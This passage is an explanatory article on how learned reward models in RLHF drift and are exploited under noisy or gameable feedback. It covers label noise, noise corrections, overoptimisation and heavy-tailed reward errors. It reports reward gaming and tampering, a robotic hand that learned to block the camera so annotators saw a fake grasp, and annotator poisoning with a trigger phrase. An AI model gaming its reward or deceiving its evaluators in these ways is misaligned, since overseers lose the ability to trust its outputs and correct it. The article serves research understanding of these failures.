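# How learned reward models drift and are manipulated under noisy or gameable feedback

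## What is a learned reward model, and in what ways can it drift?

A reward model is a function that scores an AI system's outputs and is learned from examples of judgement rather than written by hand. Developers use the scores to train the AI system, which is called the policy. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use this method because people can recognise many things that they cannot specify. For example, nobody has a formula for a good summary of a news article, but most readers can pick the better of two.

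The best-known form of the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- or two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which they preferred. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach behaviours such as a backflip. Large language models, the text generators behind products such as ChatGPT, now go through RLHF as one of several training stages. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, current version September 2026) places it beside fine-tuning on example answers and a newer stage that rewards answers a program can verify. Most of what can go wrong with RLHF starts with the reward signal being, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective".

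The true reward is what the designers want, and the proxy reward is the number that training uses in its place. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the difference as Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y), where r* is the true reward, r̃ is the proxy, x is the prompt and y is the output. A constant difference is harmless, since adding five points to every output's score doesn't change the ranking. The difference does harm when the proxy ranks a worse output above a better one, which Wang and colleagues call a misspecified reward.

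### How comparisons become a score

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, and most later work follows roughly their procedure. A labeller reads a post and two summaries and selects the better summary. The researchers take a language model, attach an extra output that returns a single number, and adjust the whole until the numbers predict the labellers' choices. The link between numbers and choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

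P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two outputs, and σ, the sigmoid function, converts the difference between them into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores 2.386 and B scores 1, the difference is 1.386, and σ(1.386) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.386)) ≈ 1/1.25 = 0.8, so the model predicts that a labeller will prefer A 80% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

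Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to find scores from labels. For each comparison the training program computes a loss, −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), and adjusts the scores to reduce the total. With a gap of 1.386, a label in favour of A adds 0.22 to the loss and a label in favour of B adds 1.61. If 80 labellers in 100 choose A, this gap gives the lowest total. The more evenly labellers split, the closer the two scores end up, whether the split comes from mistakes, differences in taste, or two summaries that are about equally good. Two labellers who each followed the formula independently on this pair would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). For comparison, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports agreement of about 73% among the contractors who labelled for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model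 from OpenAI.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes neither the predictions nor the loss. The scores therefore have no natural zero. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the loss as constraining only relative differences. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries average 0.

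The formula also assumes that errors are common when two outputs are close in quality and vanishingly rare when they are far apart, which *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) points out is one particular type of structured noise. But a tired labeller can click the wrong button on an easy pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This caps every prediction at 95% and lowers the predicted 80% in the worked case to 77%.

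### How the score trains the policy

In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the policy writes a complete summary and receives one reward for it:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy produces output y for prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a summary 20 times as likely as it was at the start, the natural log of that ratio is about 3, so with β = 0.1 the penalty lowers the summary's score by about 0.3. The average log ratio over the policy's own outputs is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is why this is called the KL penalty.

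The penalty is meant to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs near the kind on which the reward model trained. It measures only distance, so a much better output and a much worse one are penalized equally if both were equally improbable at the start. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gives the policy that is optimal under this objective, π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β). With β = 0.1, scoring 0.2 higher than another output multiplies an output's odds against it by e², or about 7, whether or not the higher-scoring output is better.

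A reward model supplies the reward, while the "value function" used in the same training programs predicts how much reward the policy will go on to collect. The two are easy to confuse because engineers often start the value function as a copy of the reward model, as both of these OpenAI teams did.

Developers can then repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the trained policy's outputs, refitting the reward model, and training the policy further. Ouyang and colleagues describe this iteration, although most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

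### Where the labels come from

A grader is a person, program or model that assigns a label or a reward. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Paid annotators like these can read a full prompt and answer and apply written instructions. They cannot ask whoever wrote the prompt what it was for, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that an annotator's guess at the intention may be wrong. Annotators also cannot tell from the text alone whether a cited source exists or whether a piece of code runs. Checking takes time, and Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that payment per item gives annotators a reason to cut corners.

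End users know what they wanted, and some later find out whether the answer worked. They often ask because they don't know the answer, so they can't judge whether it is correct. Their labels cost little to collect, but Casper and colleagues warn that they may be biased or deliberately corrupted.

A language model can also act as the judge, at a scale that no team of annotators could match. It judges using only the text and what it learned in training. Wang and colleagues argue that the target of training is then one model's approximation of human values, and that the policy can learn to produce outputs that suit that model's biases.

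Ordinary software can grade mathematics by comparing the final answer with an answer key, and programming by running the submitted code on a test suite's chosen inputs. Neither method is affected by fatigue or a confident tone. Liu and colleagues note that these checkers need problems with accessible answers, and that many of them give a score only at the end, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as sound reasoning. A test suite also gives no information about how the code handles inputs it doesn't include.

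Much of the experimental evidence on faulty rewards comes from programmatic graders, often with errors that the researchers planted. Researchers use these graders because nobody knows the true reward for a quality like helpfulness, whereas an experimenter who flips 10% of an answer key's verdicts knows exactly which ones are wrong. The results are relevant to learned reward models because the training algorithm receives only a number in either case. Wang and colleagues likewise treat human labels, AI judges and checkers as imperfect evaluators whose undeserved rewards all push the policy the same way.

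The analogy helps explain how a policy responds to a grading error, but it is much less useful for explaining how the error arises. A test suite applies one rule to every program it runs, whereas a learned reward model extrapolates from examples. The model returns a score even for outputs unlike anything in its training data, and its mistakes on those outputs follow patterns that nobody chose. Developers can also change a reward model by refitting it on new labels, which have no effect on a test suite.

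### Why correct labels do not settle the reward

Even if every label is correct, a finite set of comparisons doesn't determine the reward, because many functions fit the same comparisons. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a study of robots that learn from human teaching, uses a reward that is a weighted sum of features. The difference in score between two motions is therefore the sum, over all features, of the weight times the difference in the feature. If the two motions in every pair pass equally far from a glass on the table, the difference in the distance feature is always zero, and its weight drops out of the loss. The labels are then compatible with any weight on that feature, including one that rewards knocking the glass over.

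A related problem arises when features vary together. If the better answer in each pair is also the longer one, a preference for quality and a preference for length fit the data equally well. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the learned reward as a mixture, r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is true acceptability, s is a spurious feature that the preference data happen to reward, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward lines up with the truth. If α = 0.6, a sound, plain answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0.1 scores 0.58, while a worse, showier one with q = 0.5 and s = 1 scores 0.70. The reward model looks accurate while answers like the second are rare in the data, but a policy that learns to produce them earns a higher reward for worse answers.

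*Helping or Herding?* (2023) calls reward models underspecified when their training labels do not determine the scores of unfamiliar outputs. More data rules out some of the possible reward functions, but Casper and colleagues class the problem as fundamental because more than one function can fit even unlimited comparisons.

### Four routes to drift

Drift is a growing gap between a reward model's scores and the true reward on the outputs it currently has to score. The gap can grow even if the model's parameters stay fixed, because the outputs can change.

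A reward model becomes stale when the policy's outputs move away from the data it was trained on. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) reproduces a case from Atari games in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model rose while its actual game score plummeted. Training past the point where a higher proxy reward still brings a higher true reward is called overoptimisation.

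A reward model can also be trained on wrong labels, at the first fitting or any refitting. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, labellers chose among machine-written summaries, and the trained policy copied whole sentences 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers strongly preferred these summaries to human-written ones. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is seldom false. The researchers also suspected that labellers relied mainly on whether text was copied, because that is quick to check. The system refitted its reward model continuously, so by the time quality control caught a poor worker, some of that worker's labels could already be in the training data.

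In that example, the policy came to fit a habit the labellers already had. In other cases, the policy's behaviour makes the labels wrong. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which people judged from flat images whether a robotic hand was grasping an object. The policy learned to move the hand between the viewer and the object, and the annotators, who honestly reported what they saw on screen, could not tell this from a real grasp. The policy can also affect the labels by determining which outputs people judge. Features that the reward model overrates become more common in the feedback data, while those it underrates disappear, so labellers can no longer correct the underrating. These cases overlap with ordinary labelling error, since the copying policy also gave its labellers more and more of what they overrated.

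An outsider, or a paid annotator with private aims, can also corrupt the labels. Casper and colleagues describe a hypothetical annotator who prefers harmful behaviour whenever a chosen trigger phrase appears. A reward model trained on this annotator's comparisons could look normal until the phrase appeared. In 2023 they thought it unclear whether such attacks were feasible, though a similar attack had worked, with very few examples, on models that learn from sample instructions and answers.

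The remedy depends on the kind of error. Fresh labels on the policy's current outputs counter staleness, and Christiano and colleagues report that collecting them throughout training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. But fresh labels add more of the same error if the annotators overrate copying or look through the same badly placed camera.

Researchers often say that policies "game", "hack" or "manipulate" their rewards, but these words don't imply intention, as the copying summariser shows. Before training, the language model occasionally copied a sentence. The copied sentences were accurate, and labellers preferred them. The reward model scored them higher, so the algorithm made copying more likely, and the next round contained more copying to reward. The policy didn't need to represent the labellers or the reward model at any step. Leike and colleagues distinguish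 reward gaming, which exploits an error in the reward function, from reward tampering, which interferes with the process that computes the reward, including the feedback behind it. Selection by training could in principle produce either one.

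## What does random noise in the labels do?

A tired labeller's slip is a random error because its probability doesn't depend on the output. Errors that depend on a property of the output, such as its length, affect training differently. Random errors are the simplest to analyse because the error rate alone determines their effect on the labels.

Suppose that a fraction p of labellers would prefer A to B if nobody slipped, and that each label then flips with probability e. A label in favour of A is either an unflipped vote for A or a flipped vote for B:

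observed preference = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

With e = 0.2, a true preference of 0.80 becomes 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.2 = 0.68. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score gap is then ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.754, whereas correct labels would give 1.386. A true preference of 0.99 becomes 0.794, and its gap falls from 4.595 to 1.349.

At any flip rate below 0.5, the output that most people prefer still wins most of the labels, so each pair keeps its order. But larger gaps shrink by a larger fraction. With e = 0.2, the 80% pair keeps 54% of its gap, while the 99% pair keeps 29%. No observed preference can exceed 80% at this flip rate, so no gap can exceed 1.386.

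Because of this uneven shrinking, one score per output no longer fits all pairs exactly. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the true score gaps add up to 2.773, so A beats C 94% of the time. The flips reduce each 80% to 68%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.754, and the 94% to 76%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.179. But the two smaller gaps add up to 1.508, not 1.179. If each pair has equally many labels, the loss is lowest when the two smaller gaps are about 0.65 each. The predicted win rates are then 66% for A over B and B over C, compared with 68% in the labels, and 79% for A over C, compared with 76%.

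The order survives in that example because labellers compared all three pairs. It may not survive if they compare only some pairs. Suppose we add an output D that beats C 99% of the time, and labellers compare D only with C and never compare A with C. D's fitted score is then 1.349 above C's and A's is 1.508 above C's, so A outranks D, although D's true score is 4.595 above C's and A's is 2.773 above. A neural reward model applies what it learns from one output to similar ones, which should make such a clear reversal rare. Still, the proofs about noisy comparisons in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assume that every pair of outputs has some chance of being compared.

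Flips also make each label less informative. In the 80% pair, the majority for A shrinks from 30 to 18 points above an even split, so detecting it takes at least (30/18)² ≈ 2.8 times as many labels. Smaller reward gaps also change the policy less. With β = 1 in the KL-penalised objective, a gap of 1.386 multiplies the better output's odds by 4, while a gap of 0.754 multiplies them by only 2.1. The effect is much like that of training on correct labels with a stronger penalty.

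### Random errors in pass/fail rewards

Answer keys and test suites give a reward of 1 or 0 to each output. A false positive rewards a wrong output, and a false negative refuses reward to a correct one. A correct output therefore earns 1 − (false-negative rate) on average, and a wrong output earns the false-positive rate. The difference is J, which statisticians call Youden's index:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

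Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) work out in *Rate or Fate?* what J implies for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm. GRPO samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely.

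With a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.1, a grader gives right answers an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2, so J, the difference, is 0.7. If the policy is right half the time, the group average is 0.55, with right answers 0.35 above it and wrong ones 0.35 below. If both error rates are 0.5, right and wrong answers earn the same on average, J is 0, and training favors neither. If the false-positive rate then rises to 0.6, wrong answers earn more than right ones, J is −0.1, and training makes the policy worse.

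In their simplest model, where every answer is just right or wrong, Rad and colleagues describe the whole course of training with one equation:

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Here p is the probability of a wrong answer, η is the learning rate, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. J is the only factor on the right that can be negative, so its sign determines whether p falls or rises, and its size affects how fast. The paper estimates that at J = 0.5, training needs about twice as many steps as with a perfect grader. The factor p²(1 − p)² makes learning slow on questions that the policy nearly always gets right or wrong, and stops it if the policy never produces a right answer.

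Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated a test suite's pass-or-fail results as the true labels and flipped them at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run, with no KL penalty. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

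| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction clearly reverses at J = 0. The drop at J = −0.1 is surprisingly steep for so small a negative value. Rad and colleagues suspect this is partly because some answers grew too long, so the software cut them off and gave them zero, which added false negatives and lowered J further.

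The claim that noise changes only the speed of learning is harder to judge from this table. Every noisy run finished below the clean one, but training stopped after two passes through the data, so nobody knows whether the curves would have met. The harm also doesn't depend on J alone, since at J = 0.3 false positives did more harm than false negatives. The theory doesn't account for this difference, and if anything, its late-stage rates are better for a grader with no false negatives.

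*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) provides a less artificial check by examining real test suites. These suites are weak and accept too many programs, but they still separate correct programs from incorrect ones on average, so J is above zero. As the theory predicts, the share of false positives did not grow in any of the three families tested. It fell in one family and stayed flat in the other two, even in a follow-up twice as long, although the theory predicts that false positives eventually die out.

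### How much random noise training tolerates

The best-known result on tolerance comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems graded against an answer key, and reversed the reward on a random subset of questions, so that every wrong answer to those questions earned 1 and every right answer earned 0. The policy's accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 maths problems, started near 5%. It peaked at 75.85% with no flips and at 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped. At 50%, where J is zero, training collapsed.

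On a flipped question J is −1, so two in five questions trained the policy towards wrong answers. The policy had little chance to memorise them, which probably matters. Lv and colleagues plot 150 training steps of 128 questions each, which cover at most a third of the problems. The policy had to learn something that carried over from one question to the next, so the correctly labelled majority could outweigh the flipped questions.

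Results were much worse with other models and settings. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, report that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments when 30% of questions were flipped. J is 0.4 there, so the theory predicts slower learning and no collapse. Lv and colleagues restrict their conclusion to models that already reason well, and note that Llama did poorly even with correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi also describe experiments in which independent random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

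All of these are tests of policies trained on a noisy grader. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added noise one stage earlier, to the labels used to train a reward model. They used HelpSteer2, which rates how much better one answer is than another on a seven-point scale, and replaced a share of the ratings with random ones. With 25% replaced, the reward model scored as well on the benchmark RewardBench as it did with clean labels, and it still learned something useful with 50% replaced. Those percentages overstate the noise somewhat, because a random rating often still favours the better answer. If the replacements are spread evenly across all seven points, replacing 25% of the ratings reverses only about 11% of the preferences. The model also used a loss designed for graded ratings. No policy was trained on the model, so the effect of its remaining errors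 under optimisation is unknown.

Lv and colleagues trained policies to answer open-ended questions, using reward models of different quality. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the policies' answers on 200 prompts. A policy trained with an 85%-accurate reward model had a net advantage of only 4% over one trained with a 75%-accurate model, but a large advantage over one trained with a 65%-accurate model. These reward models differed in how much training they had received, so their mistakes came from undertraining and weren't necessarily random.

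### Why the studies seem to disagree

A loss of 4 points and a loss of 30 can both be right, because the experiments differ in ways that change how much noise lowers the score, most obviously in the amount of training. If noise halves the speed of learning, an experiment that stops early records a lower score, while one that runs until the curve flattens may record almost no loss.

A KL penalty makes the loss permanent. Under the objective in the previous section, the optimal policy's odds of a right answer are e^(J/β) times the starting model's. If β = 0.2 and the starting model is right 10% of the time, a perfect grader multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148, and the policy ends up right 94% of the time. A grader with J = 0.4 multiplies them by e², or about 7.4, and the policy ends up right 45% of the time, however long training runs. Rad and colleagues also conclude that, in GRPO with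 the penalty, the share of wrong answers settles at a level that depends on J. The experiments with losses of up to 30.7 points used a KL penalty, while Lv and colleagues did not.

Those experiments also left out clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how far one update can change an output's probability. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy score by about 6 points. A plausible reason is that clipping limits the damage from any one wrong reward.

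It also matters whether an error affects a whole question or a single answer. In a different experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, reversing up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, but reversing 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Lv and colleagues had instead expected flips on single answers to be nearly harmless, arguing that they only make correct rewards sparser.

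GRPO's arithmetic may explain why. Suppose all eight answers to a question are right. If the grader reverses the whole question, all eight score 0, no answer differs from the average, and training changes nothing. If it reverses one answer, seven score 1 and one scores 0. The average is 0.875 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the misgraded answer gets −2.65 and the others +0.38. Training then pushes hard against a right answer, when correct grades would have caused no update. These pushes cancel out on average, but they make each update noisier. Lv and colleagues used an older algorithm, PPO, which doesn't compare answers within a group, so their expectation may hold better there.

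### Corrections for random noise

If the errors really are random, the algebra that describes them can also undo them. One way is to change the loss with which a reward model learns. Nishimori and colleagues use symmetric losses, for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is a constant K, where z is the score gap in favour of the labelled winner. With flip rate e, the expected loss on a pair is

(1 − e)ℓ(z) + eℓ(−z) = (1 − 2e)ℓ(z) + eK

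This is the clean loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so the same scores minimise both the noisy and the clean loss. The usual logistic loss lacks this property. At a gap of 4.595, it is 0.01 for a correct label and 4.6 for a flipped one, so a few flips shrink a large gap. Using a symmetric loss doesn't require knowing e, only that it is below 0.5. Symmetric losses do lose information about strength of preference. The sigmoid loss, for example, is lowest at the widest possible gap on any pair with a majority, whether that majority is 55% or 99%. But Nishimori and colleagues prove that the correct order is enough for the optimal policy to improve on its starting point.

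They extend the result to errors that are more common in one direction. For instance, a labeller may tend to choose whichever answer appears first. If the answers appear in random order, these errors average out to a single flip rate. Random ordering doesn't fix their own example, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's. This annotator chooses GPT-4's answer in either position, so every pair in which GPT-3.5 did better gets the wrong label.

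For pass/fail rewards, backward correction replaces the observed reward r with (r − false-positive rate)/J, where J is 1 minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. If those rates are 0.2 and 0.1, a reward of 1 becomes 1.143 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.286. The corrected rewards then average 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The method needs both error rates, and when J is small, dividing by it greatly magnifies the differences between rewards, including those due to chance. At J = 0.1, they grow tenfold.

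Forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It weights the updates so that, on average, they point in the same direction as updates from correct rewards. With the same grader, weights of +0.1 for a rewarded answer and −0.9 for a rejected one do this, because right answers then average 0 and wrong ones −0.7. According to Gupta and Joshi, developers can estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small second model. Both corrections have to come after GRPO's normalisation, which subtracts the average and divides by the spread, and would otherwise cancel them.

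The gains depend on how well the errors match the corrections' assumptions. When researchers planted false negatives tied to answer format, forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real graders, the two corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points. The gain reached 6.7 points in a separate experiment where researchers measured a reward model's error rates on labelled examples.

None of this holds when the error rate varies from question to question. Suppose that the flip rate is 5% for 80% of comparisons and 80% for the other 20%, the confusing ones. The average is 20%. Take a confusing pair on which careful judges would prefer A 80% of the time. The observed preference is 32%, and correcting with the average rate gives (0.32 − 0.2)/0.6 = 20%, which makes the reversed preference more extreme. On an easy pair with the same true preference, the correction turns the observed 77% into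 95%, which is also wrong. Gupta and Joshi report a real case in which researchers used a model's own mistakes as labels. Forward correction failed there even with the true error rate.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that preference data mostly have this uneven kind of noise, because complex prompts produce more disagreement. Their method drops a chosen share of the examples, selecting those whose ratings fit badly with the ratings of similar texts. This should catch isolated mistakes, but it is less likely to catch a mistake that labellers make consistently on a whole class of texts, because the similar texts contain the same mistake in their ratings.

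### Noise and disagreement

Pan and colleagues also estimated how much noise public preference datasets contain, using Cleanlab, a program that flags labels likely to be wrong.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and language models | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | language models | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 38.97% |
| SHP | people | 47.77% |

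These figures count suspected errors, which nobody checked individually. The highest can't plausibly be rates of random error, because if 47.77% of SHP's labels were random flips, the factor 1 − 2e would be 0.04 and the dataset would contain almost no signal. A flagged label can also be an honest minority vote, which looks just like an error.

One label per pair can't distinguish random mistakes from real disagreement. If 60% of people want a short answer and 40% want a detailed one, the labels look the same as if everyone wanted a short answer but chose the wrong one 40% of the time. Correcting for 40% noise would turn the split into (0.6 − 0.4)/0.2 = 100% in favour of short answers, and the reward would no longer reflect the minority's preference. Agreement rates have the same problem. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors is consistent with a 16% error rate on questions that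 have one right answer, but also with honest differences of opinion and no errors at all. Asking the same person twice is more informative, because people usually repeat their preferences but seldom repeat a random mistake.

Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, studied how disagreement affects reward models. They trained small models on separate preference datasets covering summaries, web-based answers, helpfulness, harmlessness and general assistance, and found that a model trained on one dataset could lose accuracy on the others. Mixing the datasets tended to produce extreme scores and poor calibration, meaning that the model's confidence didn't match how often it was right. Larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, had these problems less. The paper's remedy is to reweight the data so that the model learns mainly what the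 datasets have in common. This is a reasonable way to find shared preferences, but it can't settle what the reward should be where people really differ.

### When random rewards raise the score

Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards, which have no connection to correctness (J = 0) and so shouldn't teach anything, raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, while rewards based on the correct answers raised it by 29.1. (Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an early account by a contributor to the work, gives 24.6 for correct rewards, so the figures changed somewhat between versions.) The gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer maths competition, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

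Gupta and Joshi set out three competing explanations. The original researchers attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how much a choice's probability can change in one step. With a typical limit of 20%, a choice with probability 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, while the cap for one with probability 0.9 is 1.08, which it can never reach because probabilities stop at 1. Random updates therefore tend to favour what the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in code, which happens to work well on these problems.

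Another group suspects contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems in training. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A further study calculates that the clipping bias is too small to matter and finds gains outside the Qwen family too, so it attributes the effect to the strength of the model. The studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, and the question is still open. Contamination best explains why the other rewards failed on newer problems, but it doesn't obviously explain the gains outside the Qwen family.

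## How does optimisation enlarge small errors in a reward model?

A labeller's mistakes vary from one label to the next, so they partly cancel over many labels, but a fitted reward model repeats the same errors throughout training. If it overrates a summary by half a point, it does so every time it scores that summary. Training moves the policy towards the outputs with the highest scores, and an output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

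### Selecting for a high score also selects for error

Suppose that each output's score is its true value plus an error. Across the policy's outputs, the true value follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is independent of the true value and normal, with mean 0 and variance s. The outputs that score x then have an average true value of

E[true value | score = x] = x/(1 + s)

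With s = 0.25, outputs that score 2 are worth 1.6 on average, and outputs that score 4 are worth 3.2. The average error is zero over all outputs, but it is 0.4 among those that score 2 and 0.8 among those that score 4.

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In this example, the best of 100 answers scores 2.80 on average, but its true value averages 2.24. The best of 10,000 scores 4.31 on average, with a true value of 3.44. The overstatement grows from 0.56 to 0.86 even though the reward model is the same in both cases.

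Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a version of this formula and point out that it implies true value rises whenever the score does. The score exaggerates the improvement, but more optimisation still helps, so errors of this sort can't explain why a policy gets worse.

### When the highest scores are nearly all error

The result changes if extreme errors are more common than under a normal distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The table compares normal errors with heavy-tailed errors drawn from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Both error distributions have a variance of 3, and the true value is standard normal in both cases.

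| Score | Average true value with normal error | Average true value with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

The heavy-tailed error exceeds 10 on about one output in 1,000, while the true value exceeds 10 on about one in 10²³. Almost every output that scores 10 therefore does so because of the error, and is about as good as one picked at random.

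Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that as the required score rises, the average true value of the outputs that meet it falls back to that of an unselected output. The proof assumes that the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value and is independent of it. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

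A KL penalty may not prevent optimisation from enlarging reward errors, even when outputs with extreme errors are rare under the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues show that if the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any reward target, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy exceeds the target within the limit.

For example, suppose the starting policy's rewards follow the t distribution from the table, so the probability of a reward above 1,000 is about 1.1 in a billion. A policy that raises this probability to 1%, and scales down the probabilities of all other rewards proportionally, increases the average reward from 0 to about 15 with a KL divergence of only 0.15. A second policy does the same for rewards above 100,000, but raises their probability only to 1 in 10,000. Its average reward is also about 15, with a KL divergence of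 0.0024. If the rewards were normal with the same variance, that much KL divergence could raise the average by at most 0.12. The second policy behaves like the starting policy 99.99% of the time, so if true value is light-tailed, it has hardly improved.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary penalised training is more likely to let both the reward and the KL divergence grow. They are more worried about setups that hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, because the policy can then gain reward by making rare errors more extreme. The problem can't arise when the reward is bounded, as with an answer key that gives only 0 or 1. But clipping rewards to a fixed range can introduce its own error. For instance, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to limit a loss once it passes the clipping threshold.

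Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's rewards on random tokens, whose distribution was ambiguous. A search for token sequences with unusually high rewards found little. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. With the same KL divergence, best-of-n could choose among more than a million answers.

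This is reasonable evidence that those two models don't have the extreme errors the theorem requires. It is indirect, because the tests measured rewards rather than errors and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy's true value grow without limit if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value itself has no upper limit.

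It matters a great deal whether a reward model's errors are independent of true value, as an example from Kwa and colleagues shows. Suppose true value is standard normal and the reward model scores every output correctly except those with true values between −1 and 1, where it makes normal errors with mean 0 and variance 4. These errors are light-tailed, and they don't overrate any level of quality on average. But an error of 10 is far more likely than a true value of 10, so almost every output scoring above 10 has a true value of at most 1. (Kwa and colleagues say the average true value approaches 0 as the score rises, but direct calculation gives 1.) If the same errors affected all outputs, those scoring 10 would have an average true value of 2, and those scoring 20 would average 4.

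The errors of real reward models probably depend on answer quality. For instance, if a reward model favours length, a policy that keeps lengthening its answers eventually increases the error while making the answers worse. Gao and colleagues report seeing policies produce very long answers where a short one would have been better.

### Frozen reward models in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which a frozen reward model's scores rose while the game score fell. They normally trained the agent and its reward model together, collecting new comparisons throughout. For this experiment, they froze the reward model from the most successful run in each of nine games.

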